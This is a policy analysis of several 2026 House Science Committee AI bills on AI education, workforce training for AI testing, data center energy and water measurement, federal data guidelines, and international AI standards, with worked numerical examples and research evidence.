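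Google and the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, support the bill, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 5584, LIFT AI Act* (2026). Companies that sell AI to schools would benefit if more teachers felt comfortable using it. That is no reason to reject the bill, but the NSF should make sure the lessons also cover when not to use AI.

### Scholarships with no money set aside

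Vince Fong, a California Republican, introduced the NSF AI Education Act in September 2025 with two Democrats, Andrea Salinas of Oregon and Brittany Pettersen of Colorado. The committee replaced its text with the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 5351* (2026), which would let the NSF:

- pay tuition, fees and a stipend for up to five years for undergraduate and graduate students, including those at community colleges, whose degrees relate to AI;
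- pay for teachers, classroom aides and other school staff to spend up to a year learning about AI, in partnership with industry;
- add money to existing grants so that college students and faculty can get similar training;
- fund research on teaching AI, preparing teachers, and how AI affects pupils' learning;
- set up regional groups in which teachers and principals help one another.

The scholarships and fellowships are only for US citizens, nationals and permanent residents. A foreign doctoral student could use the shared computers under the CREATE AI Act but couldn't get one of these awards.

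Almost everything on the list is optional, because the text says the NSF "may" do it. The bill would authorize $1,055,060,000 a year from fiscal 2027 through 2031, or nearly $5.3 billion in all. This authorization would cover the NSF's AI research as well as education, because the bill adds it to the funding clause for a whole section of the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. The 2020 law set the same amount for fiscal 2025, so the bill would mostly renew an expired ceiling.

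None of the money is reserved for scholarships, so the NSF could comply with the law without funding any. If it spent 5% of the total on scholarships and each student cost $40,000 a year, it could support about 1,300 students at a time.

The required report would come late and might not show whether the scholarships worked. The NSF would have seven years to write it. If the bill became law in early 2027, the report would be due in early 2034, more than two years after the last authorized fiscal year ended. The NSF "may, as practicable" include the number of students it supported, the share who finished their degrees and the share who went into related jobs, but it wouldn't have to include any of these figures.

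Even a complete set of those figures could overstate the program's effect. Suppose 1,000 students get scholarships and 900 finish their degrees. If 86% of similar students finish without scholarships, the program produced about 40 extra graduates, not 900. The NSF could get a much better estimate by awarding scholarships at random among equally rated applicants and tracking both those who received them and those who didn't, but the bill doesn't require any comparison.

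### The two defeated amendments

As introduced, the *NSF AI Education Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would also have required the NSF to establish up to eight "Centers of AI Excellence" at community colleges and technical schools, if Congress provided the money. The committee's replacement dropped the centers, outreach to rural and tribal colleges, a specific fellowship for industry professionals who teach, and a priority for students who combine AI with teaching, manufacturing or farming.

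*Fong AI Education Bill Passes Committee* (2026), from the office of the sponsor, Rep. Vince Fong, still lists the teaching fellowships and the emphasis on education, manufacturing and agriculture, although the replacement dropped these provisions. The NSF could probably fund both under more general clauses, but the replacement no longer directs it to favor those fields.

Salinas tried to put the centers back with an amendment that repeated most of the original section but changed "shall establish" to "may establish". A community college or technical school would have applied with at least one partner, such as a company, a university or a local government. It would have had to show that local employers needed the workers and explain how it would measure results. The centers would have shared teaching methods and arranged apprenticeships and internships.

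The second amendment, from Valerie Foushee, concerned ExpandAI, an existing NSF program that supports AI research and education at colleges that have less of both. According to the House Science Committee's copy, it would have required the NSF to make competitive awards to nonprofits, historically Black colleges, other minority-serving institutions, tribal colleges, and colleges outside the top 100 for federal research spending. Recipients could have used the awards to hire faculty, start research programs, buy access to computers or prepare graduates for advanced study.

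The committee defeated both amendments in recorded votes. Neither the majority's record nor the committee Democrats' record includes the tallies or the Republicans' reasons. Democrats wanted AI funding to reach colleges that usually don't receive it. California Community Colleges and two local college organizations had endorsed Fong's bill, so the centers presumably mattered to some of its supporters too.

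The best argument against the amendments is probably that they duplicate what already exists. The 2020 law already has a provision on national centers for AI education, linked to an NSF program for two-year colleges, and Salinas's text would have replaced that provision. The NSF can also run ExpandAI without a statute. Foushee's version would have required awards at a time when the NSF was already funding a smaller share of proposals. Some Republicans may also have disliked its focus on minority-serving institutions, which the Trump administration has treated as a form of racial preference.

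Cost is a weaker argument because neither amendment authorized extra money, the centers were optional, and Foushee's text barred the NSF from duplicating existing awards. A statute would also have made ExpandAI harder to cancel, as H.R. 9363 would for the AI testing center. The idea hasn't always divided the parties. FedScoop's *Bipartisan House bill seeks to boost NSF program to expand AI access* describes a separate ExpandAI bill from a bipartisan pair of members. The committee approved a similar bill by voice vote in 2024, according to Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space, and Technology Committee*.

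### People who can test and govern AI

Lofgren's Workforce for AI Trust Act is about training people to test and oversee AI systems. A hospital that buys an AI system to read scans, for example, needs someone besides a programmer to test it on the hospital's own patients, decide what error rate is acceptable, and stop using it if it gets worse.

The replacement text, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9334* (2026), would let the NSF fund graduate and postdoctoral fellowships of up to three years. Fellows could come from any discipline, including the social sciences and humanities, and would work with AI researchers on making systems more trustworthy. They could spend time at a government agency, a national laboratory or a company. Universities would apply on the fellows' behalf and have to explain how they would share the findings. As with Fong's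 scholarships, fellows must be citizens, nationals or permanent residents.

The bill would also require NSF panels reviewing AI proposals to include perspectives from several fields, such as law, ethics and linguistics, "as practicable and appropriate." This could matter more than the fellowships, because it would affect AI research proposals across the agency even if Congress provided no new money. But it could also slow reviews, and a philosopher would add little to a panel on chip design. The NSF should be able to use the "as practicable and appropriate" qualifier to make exceptions in such cases.

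NIST would have to write an AI workforce framework, a shared list of jobs and the tasks, knowledge and skills they involve. An entry for an AI tester might include running prompt injection attacks, knowing enough statistics to interpret a failure rate, and writing a report that a manager can use. A college could build a certificate around the entry, and an employer could use the same terms in a job advertisement. NIST would also have to help make the framework compatible with other workforce frameworks, including a similar federal one for cybersecurity jobs, and avoid unnecessary duplication.

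The bill requires NIST to publish the framework within a year of developing it but sets no deadline for developing it. It also requires periodic updates, which the framework will need if AI systems take over some of the tasks on the list.

The committee adopted two Democratic amendments to this bill. One, from Emilia Sykes of Ohio, adds AI's impact on the workforce and economy to the research that the NSF supports under the 2020 law. According to *Rep. Sykes Secures Adoption of Workforce Amendment* (Office of Rep. Emilia Sykes, 2026), this includes jobs, local economies and consumer costs. Sykes pointed to Akron, in her district, which had to rebuild its economy after its rubber industry declined. She also worried about companies using AI and personal data to charge each customer as much as possible. The House Science Committee text doesn't mention prices, but "economy" is broad enough to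 cover them.

The other, from Foushee, would let NIST pay universities and nonprofit research organizations for independent tests of AI risks. The committee's text includes tests "in realistic environments with actual users", which can find problems that laboratory tests miss. For example, a benefits chatbot might answer every official test question correctly and still fail applicants who describe their income in an unexpected way.

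The amendment is a good addition, since the rest of the bill trains testers without giving them anything to test. However, NIST would choose what to fund, so the testers would be more independent of AI companies than of the government. The amendment also doesn't give testers access to unreleased models or protect them from lawsuits by developers, the same weakness as in the flaw reporting bill.

### Where the bills overlap

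The three bills have different audiences, but the LIFT AI Act and the NSF AI Education Act would support much of the same work. A university that wanted to develop a ninth-grade AI course, train teachers to use it and measure the results could plausibly apply under either. Both bills let the NSF use existing programs, so the agency could run a single competition for both. It could also relabel work it already funds.

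The scholarships also overlap with the Workforce for AI Trust Act. A doctoral student who designs safety tests could qualify for a scholarship because Fong's bill covers degrees related to the "assessment" of AI, and for a fellowship because the research concerns trustworthiness. A historian studying how people came to trust earlier technologies would have a much better chance at the fellowship than at the scholarship. The NSF also has a Federal AI Scholarship-for-Service Program, which pays for students' education in return for government work. Fong's scholarships would not require that work. Lofgren's bill would have NIST help the NSF choose which colleges qualify for the existing program.

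Congress would also have to reconcile H.R. 5351 and H.R. 9334, which both insert a new subparagraph (D) in the same place in the 2020 law and both create a new subsection (g). If both passed unchanged, the law could have two different provisions under the same letter. Lawyers can easily fix this before a floor vote, or Congress could combine the bills.

### Do AI lessons and teacher training work?

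The bills are based on the assumptions that lessons will make pupils better at using AI and that trained teachers will give better lessons. In 2023, little evidence supported the first assumption. *AI literacy in K-12* (Casal-Otero, Catala and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 179 publications from around the world and found hardly any projects that had checked whether students understood AI concepts afterward.

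Some of the positive results are self-reported. In *Creation and Evaluation of a Pretertiary Artificial Intelligence (AI) Curriculum*, Chiu, Meng and colleagues (2022) studied 335 secondary school students in Hong Kong, who felt more competent and had a better attitude toward learning about AI after taking an AI course. That is encouraging, but a student who feels competent may still accept a chatbot's invented quotation, perhaps more readily than before.

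Research on teacher training in other subjects is stronger. *Strengthening the Research Base That Informs STEM Instructional Improvement Efforts* (Lynch, Hill and colleagues, 2019) combined 95 studies of training and curriculum programs in science, technology and mathematics. On average, the programs raised pupils' results by 0.21 standard deviations, enough to move a typical pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. Programs did better when teachers learned to use particular classroom materials and met to discuss problems.

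But training can improve teachers' knowledge without helping their pupils. Garet, Heppen and colleagues (2016), in *Focusing on Mathematical Knowledge*, randomly assigned fourth-grade teachers to 93 hours of mathematics training or to their usual training. The first group scored 21 percentile points higher on a test of mathematical knowledge, but their pupils did no better than the other teachers' pupils. AI training could be harder to get right, because the tools change much faster than fourth-grade arithmetic. So the NSF shouldn't judge AI training only by how many teachers complete it.

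Learning about AI is also different from learning with it. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized experiment with nearly 1,000 high school mathematics students in Turkey. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than those without one, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without it. A version that gave teacher-designed hints improved practice scores by 127% and largely avoided the harm on the exam. GPT-4 is now old, but the risk that students let a chatbot do the thinking remains.

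An amendment from George Whitesides, included in the House Science Committee's text, addresses this kind of risk by adding workshops to the NSF AI Education Act's research grants. Participants would identify gaps in the data and published findings on how classroom AI affects children. The same grants could also pay for trials to fill those gaps.

Such trials need to be fairly large. Suppose an AI literacy course improves scores by 0.2 standard deviations, close to the average for the science and mathematics programs. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, researchers would need about 390 pupils in each group if they could assign pupils individually. In practice they would usually assign whole classes, and pupils in the same class tend to get similar scores. If classes have 25 pupils and differences between classes account for 15% of the variation in scores, they would need about 1,800 pupils,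 or 72 classes, in each group. Adjusting for pupils' earlier test scores would reduce that number. A pilot at two or three schools would still be too small to show whether the course works, so the NSF would do better to fund a few large trials than dozens of small ones.

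## The data center bill: measuring energy and water use

The Data Infrastructure Energy Measurement and Standards Act (H.R. 9372) concerns the data centers that house AI's computers. Its sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, represents a northern Virginia district with more than 300 data centers and around 200 more planned. He told the committee that communities there have to decide whether to accept data centers "without knowing exactly how much energy and water they use" (Davidson, 2026, *House committee advances data center study bill*).

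Data center operators can read their own electricity and water meters, but outsiders often can't see the readings. Operators that publish figures can choose what to count. One might report a single site, and another its worldwide total. Some include the water that power plants use to generate their electricity, while others count only the water piped to the building.

Even the bill's supporters have trouble reporting the numbers clearly. The Office of Rep. Suhas Subramanyam's *Rep. Subramanyam’s Legislation to Create Data Center Energy Measurement Standards* (2026) warns that data centers could account for 12% of all US "energy usage" by 2028. That figure appears to be the high end of a 2024 Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory forecast, which covered only electricity, a much smaller total than all energy. The release also puts data centers' water use at 160 billion gallons a year, without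 citing a source or explaining whether that includes water used at power plants.

### Two ratios that ignore size

The industry usually measures energy efficiency by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total energy a facility uses divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. A PUE of 1.0 would mean that no energy went to cooling, lighting or losses in the power supply. Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the number of liters of water a site uses for each kilowatt-hour its computing equipment uses, and a lower number is better on both measures.

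Both are ratios, so a huge facility can score well. Here are two invented data centers that run all year:

| | Large data center | Small data center |
|---|---|---|
| Power used by computing equipment | 100 megawatts | 10 megawatts |
| PUE | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Electricity per year | 964 million kWh | 131 million kWh |
| WUE | 0.2 liters per kWh | 1.8 liters per kWh |
| Water per year | 46 million gallons | 42 million gallons |

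The large center has much better scores, but it uses seven times as much electricity and slightly more water. Its yearly water total also doesn't show when the water is used. The center would average about 127,000 gallons a day, but if it used half the total in the three hottest months, it would need about 250,000 gallons a day when the town had the least water to spare.

An operator can also improve one score while worsening the other. Evaporating water removes heat with little electricity, so it can lower a site's PUE while raising its WUE. PUE can also get worse when a facility uses less electricity. Suppose the computers draw 10 megawatts and everything else draws 2, for a PUE of 1.2. If better chips cut the computers' draw to 8 megawatts and everything else stays the same, the PUE rises to 1.25, even though the total has fallen from 12 megawatts to 10.

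National estimates also show that PUE can improve while electricity use grows. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard et al., 2026) estimates that the average PUE improved from 1.55 in 2018 to 1.45 in 2024 and will reach 1.36 in 2030. It projects that data centers' electricity use will more than triple between 2024 and 2030.

### How much of the forecast is guesswork?

The closest thing to an official estimate is a report by Smith and colleagues at Berkeley Lab, which the Energy Department funded. They estimate that US data centers used 192 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billions of kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2024, 4.7% of the national total. Their central forecast for 2030 is 649 TWh, or 11.8%, within a range of 521 to 843 TWh. That range spans 322 TWh, much more than data centers used in 2024.

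These figures don't come from reading meters. The researchers estimate how many servers are running from shipment data and assumptions about how long servers last, then multiply by the average power each one draws and by PUE. They also tested what happens when they change one set of assumptions at a time:

| Changed assumption | 2030 use | Change | Source of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI servers answering users' requests are busier and draw more power when idle | 782 TWh | +133 | Very little measured data from commercial centers |
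| 15% fewer AI chips | 578 TWh | −71 | Forecasts keep changing, and some chips may be abroad |
| AI chips last four years instead of five | 590 TWh | −59 | Little information on when operators retire them |
| 15% more custom-designed AI chips | 664 TWh | +15 | Companies rarely disclose how many they install |

The first row accounts for about 70% of the gap between the central forecast and the top of the range, and chip lifetimes account for almost half the gap to the bottom. Operators know both for their own equipment, so missing data probably explains more than half of the full range, though the effects overlap and this is a rough figure. Better measurements still couldn't show how much people will use AI in 2030, and the range excludes shocks such as a technical breakthrough or a shortage of grid power.

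Even some basic figures are disputed, such as how much power an idle AI server draws. Measurements at Brookhaven National Laboratory suggested 20% of the server's maximum. Industry experts told Smith and colleagues that the figure could reach 50% in commercial centers that keep servers ready to answer quickly, while a hardware architect at a chip manufacturer supported the 20% figure.

Other organizations' forecasts vary at least as much. *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026), from EPRI, the electric power industry's research institute, projects that data centers will use 9% to 17% of US electricity by 2030. In early 2025 the International Energy Agency expected about 430 TWh, a third below Berkeley Lab's central forecast.

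Estimates of past use also differ. The Energy Institute, an industry body, put data center use at nearly 313 TWh in 2025, as McCarthy reported for Canary Media. Berkeley Lab's growth rate implies about 234 TWh for the same year. The two estimates may cover different things, since Berkeley Lab excludes cryptocurrency mining, but a gap that large is a good reason to agree on definitions.

### From "shall" to "may"

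Subramanyam introduced the bill on June 18, 2026, with Jay Obernolte and Valerie Foushee. As introduced, the *Data Infrastructure Energy Measurement and Standards Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would have required NIST to run a measurement research program and authorized $10 million a year for it from fiscal 2027 through 2029.

A week later the committee adopted Subramanyam's replacement text, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9372* (House Science Committee, 2026). It changes "shall" to "may" and removes the funding. If NIST never started the program, it wouldn't have to give Congress the two briefings in the bill. The committee's summary still describes the bill as directing NIST to improve measurement.

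If NIST did go ahead, it would consult the Energy Secretary and could work on:

- methods for measuring the energy and water used by whole data centers and by particular jobs, including training an AI model and running it for users;
- how a center's electricity demand changes over time, depending on its equipment, its workload and the local climate;
- gaps in the data that researchers and forecasters can get, and the risks those gaps create;
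- standard metrics, ways to share data, and international measurement standards.

The energy used by a particular job is hard to measure because the result depends on how idle power is counted. For example, a server might draw 1,000 watts when busy and 200 when idle, be busy 20% of the time, and answer 600 requests an hour. Each request uses about 0.33 watt-hours if only the busy periods are counted, or 0.6 if the idle power is divided among the requests as well. A company could defend either number, so a customer comparing two AI services needs to know which method each company used.

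The bill also covers electricity that a data center generates for itself, known as behind-the-meter power because the utility's meter doesn't record it. Including it is sensible because a forecast based on utilities' sales figures would miss it. A third of planned data centers would generate power this way, mostly from natural gas, according to a study by the research firm Cleanview, described in E&E News' *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*.

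The bill would not require data center operators to report anything. NIST could support "data sharing mechanisms" and would work with the Energy Department to archive any data they obtained and promote its "full and open exchange" with federal and state agencies, researchers and companies, where practicable. The bill also lacks the confidentiality clause in the AI Security and Innovation Act, so operators worried about revealing their computing capacity to competitors would have good reason to withhold their data.

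The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, endorsed the bill, according to Rep. Valerie Foushee's office. Daniel Webster cast the only vote against it.

### The liquid cooling review

The only work the amended bill requires is a review of liquid cooling, which Obernolte added. The committee's summary describes a technology assessment by the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, and guidance for federal agencies. But the House Science Committee's *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9372* (2026) assigns the review to the Energy Department's Office of Science and doesn't require government-wide guidance. The summary closely matches the title of H.R. 5332, a separate bill that Obernolte introduced in 2025 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), so someone may have copied the description from there.

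Liquids carry heat away from densely packed chips much better than air does. The Office of Science would compare direct-to-chip cooling, which pumps coolant past the hottest components, with immersion cooling, which submerges the electronics in a fluid that doesn't conduct electricity. It would also have to examine leaks and pump failures, uses for the waste heat, and whether data centers should generally choose liquid cooling over air.

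The office would have to begin within 30 days of enactment and report within 90, which could leave only two months to cover ten topics, including designing reference layouts for racks, rows and whole rooms. The bill authorizes no money for this either.

Liquid cooling could help operators fit more computing into the same building, but it won't reduce total electricity use much. Smith and colleagues put the average PUE of facilities serving AI equipment at 1.145 in 2024, so eliminating all the energy spent on cooling and other overhead would save less than 13% of an average facility's electricity. Liquid cooling doesn't always save water either, because some systems remove heat from the building by evaporating water. The amendment lists water as a possible coolant but doesn't specifically call for estimates of how much each approach would consume.

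### The amendment Rivas didn't offer

Luz Rivas had an amendment that would have let NIST study how data centers' energy and water use affects nearby communities. She held it back after what she described as a threat to pull the bill.

Babin had welcomed "constructive amendments" that morning in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*. In the reply Roll Call quoted, he told Rivas that offering an idea doesn't guarantee its consideration, but he did not object to the study itself.

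As Rivas described it, the amendment would have given NIST something to study without requiring anything of companies, so it is hard to see what the objection would be. Members of both parties had proposed similar research that spring. Dina Titus, a Nevada Democrat, wanted a federal report on data centers' water use, utility bills and better data collection, according to the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to H.R. 9022, as Reported* (2026). Troy Nehls, a Texas Republican, proposed a study of their effects on water and power in rural communities, in another text the committee published (2026).

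Babin's opening statement presented data center construction as an American advantage over China, so the majority may have worried that a study of local harms would help opponents of construction. Jurisdiction is another possible reason, since utility costs fall mainly under the Energy and Commerce Committee.

### Would residents get answers?

NIST's metrics could help a little with electricity bills. Household bills depend less on how much electricity a data center uses each year than on how much capacity the utility builds for it and who covers the cost. Suppose a utility spends $120 million on lines for a center that asked for 200 megawatts, and the center uses half of that and pays half the cost. If 200,000 households cover the rest, each pays $300 before interest.

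Good data from existing centers might have prevented that mistake, because the utility could have checked what share of their requested capacity similar centers use. Nobody has documented this share well yet. Smith and colleagues assume 50%, which means that data centers would need 148 gigawatts of grid connections in 2030. At 60%, they would need about 123 gigawatts for the same electricity, a difference of roughly the output of 25 large nuclear reactors.

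State and federal regulators decide who pays, and even a perfect forecast wouldn't settle that question. In June the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission opened an inquiry into whether regional grids divide the cost of upgrades fairly (Marshall, 2026, *US data centers’ electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says*). The House also took up the question in a separate bill on data centers' electricity costs, which it passed in September 2026.

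Residents' questions about water are even more local. The same 46 million gallons could be a minor concern for a city that supplies recycled wastewater and a serious problem for a town that depends on one shrinking aquifer. A resident would want to know where the water comes from, how much of it evaporates, and how much the center uses in August. WUE includes none of this information. NIST could design metrics that do, but residents would see the results only if the operator published them. In a July statement, Matsui (2026), a California Democrat on the Energy and Commerce Committee, complained about data center deals made "in the dead of night" and called for companies to be open with local communities.

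Voluntary metrics would be most useful to those with the power to require them. A county could approve a data center only if the operator agreed to report monthly water use and peak electricity demand by NIST's methods. The county wouldn't need to invent its own definitions, and it could compare the results with those from other counties that did the same. Subramanyam's district, which already has hundreds of data centers, would be a good place to start.

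The federal government could also require reporting. In March 2026 the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Energy Department's statistics agency, began voluntary pilot surveys in Texas, Washington state and the area around the District of Columbia. EIA (2026) identified 196 companies to approach and planned to ask each about at least one data center. In April the agency told Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley that it would finish the pilots by September 30 and then develop a mandatory survey, according to the Office of Sen. Elizabeth Warren (2026). NIST's definitions would be much more valuable if companies had to answer a survey that used them, but H.R. 9372 doesn't mention the EIA or require the two agencies to use the same terms.

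Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, has proposed a more direct approach in S. 4213, which would require data center operators to report their energy and water use to state or federal agencies (U.S. Senate, 2026). The bill would still need good definitions, or operators could comply by reporting figures that aren't comparable.

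## Two bills on federal data and international technical standards

The federal government publishes hundreds of thousands of datasets, but many need a lot of cleaning before anyone can train an AI model on them. The AI-Ready Federal Data Guidelines Act (H.R. 9341) would have NIST advise agencies on preparing such data. The USA Act (H.R. 9326) is meant to bring more Americans into the meetings where experts write international AI standards.

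### A storm database that could mislead a model

The National Weather Service's Storm Events Database goes back to 1950. Anyone can download it as spreadsheet files, but a developer using it to predict storm damage would soon have problems.

Some of the trouble is with the format. Property damage appears as text, such as "25.00K" for $25,000, which software has to convert into a number. The "magnitude" column contains both wind speeds in knots, such as 60, and hail sizes in inches, such as 1.75.

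The labels that identify each example for a model have also changed. The database records only tornadoes before 1955, tornadoes, thunderstorm winds and hail from 1955 through 1995, and 48 kinds of event from 1996. A model trained on all of it might wrongly learn that the United States had no floods before 1996. The Weather Service explains the change in its documentation, but a program that collects only the data files would miss the explanation.

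Developers also need the legal right to use the data. They mostly have it for storm records, because work by federal employees generally has no copyright in the United States. Other public data comes with conditions. For example, the Federal Election Commission publishes political donors' names and employers, but federal law bars people from selling that information or using it for commercial purposes. A company would want to know whether training a paid chatbot is a commercial use.

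### What the guidelines would cover

Brian Babin and Zoe Lofgren introduced H.R. 9341 together. The committee amended it without replacing the whole text. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI-Ready Federal Data Guidelines Act* (2026), NIST would consult the White House science and budget offices and the Energy Department, then write voluntary guidelines on:

- formatting data so that AI systems can interpret it;
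- labeling, including automated methods and review by experts;
- judging whether a dataset is good enough for AI use;
- documentation, such as a note about the 1996 change in the storm records;
- keeping datasets up to date;
- giving software easier access to public information.

NIST would also have to address ways of checking whether a dataset meets the guidelines. It could try these out in pilots of up to a year, with at most two at a time. NIST would give priority to pilots in fields such as biotechnology, and in fields where agencies already have AI-ready data. The preference for AI-ready data is a little odd, since NIST would probably learn more from datasets that aren't ready.

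The list doesn't mention permissions. The bill would also repeal a 2020 provision that required NIST to write guidance on documenting training data, including its authorized uses and the privacy of people in it. NIST could still cover authorized uses under documentation, but it would no longer be specifically required to.

The bill sets no deadline for the guidelines, and NIST's first briefing to Congress would be due a year after it published them. The bill authorizes no money and bars NIST from moving funds from its other work. Agencies could ignore the guidelines. Under a stricter Senate bill from Republican Ted Budd and Democrat Andy Kim, the White House science office would have agencies implement NIST's guidelines, according to Bloomberg Government's *Government to Ready Data for AI Firms in Bipartisan Senate Bill* (2026).

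### The privacy amendment

April McClain Delaney added the only amendment. It would require NIST's director to make the guidelines consistent with data privacy statutes, according to the House Science Committee.

Records that look harmless can identify people when combined. Suppose a ZIP code has 8,000 residents, spread evenly over 80 years of age and two sexes. There are about 58,400 possible combinations of birth date and sex, so roughly 87% of residents would have a combination that nobody else there shares. A health dataset with ZIP code, birth date and sex but no names could therefore identify most of them to anyone who also had a voter list with birth dates. The storm database has a milder version of this problem. It lists the age and sex of people killed by storms, along with the date and type of place, and someone could find the name in a local newspaper.

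Training adds another risk, because models sometimes memorize parts of their training data. If an agency published someone's home address by mistake and removed it a week later, a company's model trained on the data during that week might still repeat the address, and the agency could not correct the model.

The amendment is worth having, especially in a bill that encourages automated access, but agencies already have to obey privacy law. It would help most if NIST told them to check what a dataset could reveal when combined with others. A 2018 law on open government data already recognizes this risk, so NIST could reasonably count that law among the statutes the guidelines have to match.

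### How experts write an international AI standard

H.R. 9341 would also have NIST follow Circular A-119, a White House budget office policy that directs agencies to use standards from consensus bodies where practical instead of developing their own. The USA Act deals with American participation in those bodies.

A technical standard is an agreed specification for how to make, test or manage something. The main international committee for AI standards is SC 42, a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). One of its best-known standards is ISO/IEC 42001, on how an organization should manage its AI. A company that follows it assigns responsibility for its AI systems, assesses their risks, audits its own work and fixes the problems it finds. An outside auditor can certify the company, but the certificate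 covers how the company manages its AI and doesn't show that any particular model is safe.

SC 42 took about four years to produce the standard. It set up an advisory group on the idea in October 2019 and approved the project a year later, according to its parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024). ISO and IEC published the standard in December 2023.

ISO's procedure starts with a vote on whether to develop a standard. A majority of the countries participating in the committee must agree, and at least five must offer experts. A working group then writes drafts. Its members act, at least formally, as independent experts rather than as representatives of their countries. The national standards bodies comment on the draft and later vote on it, usually twice.

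To pass, a draft needs support from two-thirds of the participating countries, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast can be negative. If 30 participating countries and ten others vote, at least 20 of the 30 must vote yes, and 11 "no" votes among the 40 would block the draft. The United States and China have one vote each, however many experts they send. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private nonprofit, votes for the United States. A government agency represents China, according to Clingendael's *China's rise as a standards power*.

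### How a voluntary standard can become compulsory

ISO/IEC 42001 is a voluntary standard, but buyers can require it. For example, a federal hospital system buying software that transcribes doctors' conversations might accept bids only from companies with a 42001 certificate. A company without one would lose the contract, even though no law requires certification. If enough buyers did the same, companies would have to meet the standard to stay in the market.

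Legislators can also write a standard into law. Colorado's AI act, as passed in 2024, named ISO/IEC 42001 as one of the benchmarks for judging whether a company's risk management was reasonable. Trade rules have a wider effect. Sheehan and Feldgoise (2023) explain in *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards* that World Trade Organization members are supposed to base their product rules on international standards instead of domestic ones that favor local firms. A country can abuse this rule by getting a weak international body to approve its own standard and then requiring that standard at home.

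At an April 2026 meeting on AI standards, Chinese companies and officials concluded that standards had become critical for access to overseas markets, according to *SAC/SC42 Artificial Intelligence April Updates* (2026) from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards work.

### What the USA Act would pay for

Daniel Webster, who sponsored the USA Act with Jay Obernolte, introduced an earlier version in 2025. He said it would ensure that "the United States, not Beijing" remained the leader, according to Villages-News' *Webster introduces USA Act to strengthen American leadership in global standards* (2025).

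As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Utilize Standards for All Act* (2026) would have federal agencies tell NIST which AI standards work they take part in. NIST would build a website that lists international projects and explains how to join them. Within a year, it would brief Congress on the main standards in progress, the agencies involved, and where holding meetings in the United States would help. The bill's long title also refers to action by the State Department, but the text contains no duties for that department.

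The bill's grants would help organizations host standards meetings in the United States. Each grant could cover up to half the cost of a meeting, up to a maximum that NIST would set. The pilot would begin within 180 days if Congress provided money, and end five years after enactment.

NIST would have two years from enactment to recommend making the grants permanent, if it thought them worthwhile. If it started the pilot as late as allowed, it would have about 18 months of experience on which to base that recommendation. Its first required briefing on whether the grants were working would not come until the pilot's third year.

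The committee replaced the bill's text in July but seems to have kept the main parts. ASME's *USA Act Highlights Importance of U.S. Leadership in International Standards*, published after the committee approved the bill, mentions the website, the coordination and the five-year pilot. ASME is an engineering society that writes standards, so it might be able to apply for the grants.

### The July amendments

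ASME points out that taking part in standards work is expensive. Experts may have to travel abroad and attend meetings over a long period, which is easier for a large technology company than for a university department or a ten-person firm.

Three of the four amendments address this. One from Valerie Foushee aims to increase participation by American stakeholders. Suzanne Bonamici of Oregon added two narrower ones, according to the House Science Committee. One would require NIST's briefing to assess what keeps small and medium-sized businesses, universities and nonprofits out of AI standards work, and to recommend solutions. The other would have NIST, in awarding grants, consider applicants that make meetings easier to join. An organizer that offered free remote access or cheaper registration might benefit.

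Foushee's other amendment would protect sensitive information from improper release. That makes sense because the bill would have agencies report their activities and NIST publish lists of projects. For instance, a defense agency's interest in an obscure standard might reveal what it plans to buy.

The grants also wouldn't remove what Lofgren considers the biggest obstacle to holding these meetings in the United States, which is the government's own limits on visas for foreign experts (Lofgren, 2026, *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Markup of H.R. 3168*). An organizer has little reason to accept a grant for half the cost of a U.S. venue if a third of the committee can't enter the country. The Science Committee also has no jurisdiction over immigration law.

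### Is China taking over AI standards?

In support of the bill, Babin said in *Opening Statement of Chairman Babin at Full Committee Markup* that the number of ISO secretariats held by China rose 58% between 2011 and 2021 while the American number stayed flat. A secretariat runs a committee's business, such as its schedule and ballots.

The totals make the figure less alarming. Sheehan and Feldgoise found that China held 69 secretariats in 2021, fewer than Germany, the United States, Britain, France or Japan. If the two counts are comparable, China started with about 44 and gained 25. It had slightly more in 2016 than in 2021, so all of the growth came in the first half of the decade Babin cited.

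Other measures support his argument more strongly. By late 2024 China was the most active participant across ISO and IEC, and its leadership positions in their technical committees had grown five- to 17-fold over a few decades, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024).

In AI standards, the United States still holds the top positions. ANSI runs SC 42's secretariat, and Wael Diab, an American, chairs the committee until the end of 2027, according to ISO. But China is gaining leadership positions below that level. In November 2024 it led one of SC 42's five main working groups, on computing methods, while an American led the one on data. By December 2025 China led both, according to SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025). This fits China's stated plans, which included leadership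 roles in standards for data, governance and trustworthiness (SESEC, 2025).

The change in the data group also matters for H.R. 9341. Chinese experts led the work on ISO/IEC 5259-4, a standard for managing the quality of machine learning data. Since NIST's guidelines would have to fit a policy that favors consensus standards, NIST might refer American agencies to this one. That would be fine if the standard is good, but it shows that leading a working group can affect other countries.

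More than 100 Chinese experts take part in SC 42, and they have led six of its publications. Two of the six are technical reports, which only give information, and two are technical specifications, a step below a full standard. The number of experts doesn't give China extra votes, because each country has one vote on a formal ballot. That would have applied even in Chengdu in November 2025, when China hosted SC 42's parent committee and sent 29 experts to a meeting of just over 100 delegates, according to SESEC's *China Hosted Second Plenary Meeting of ISO/IEC JTC1 in 2025*.

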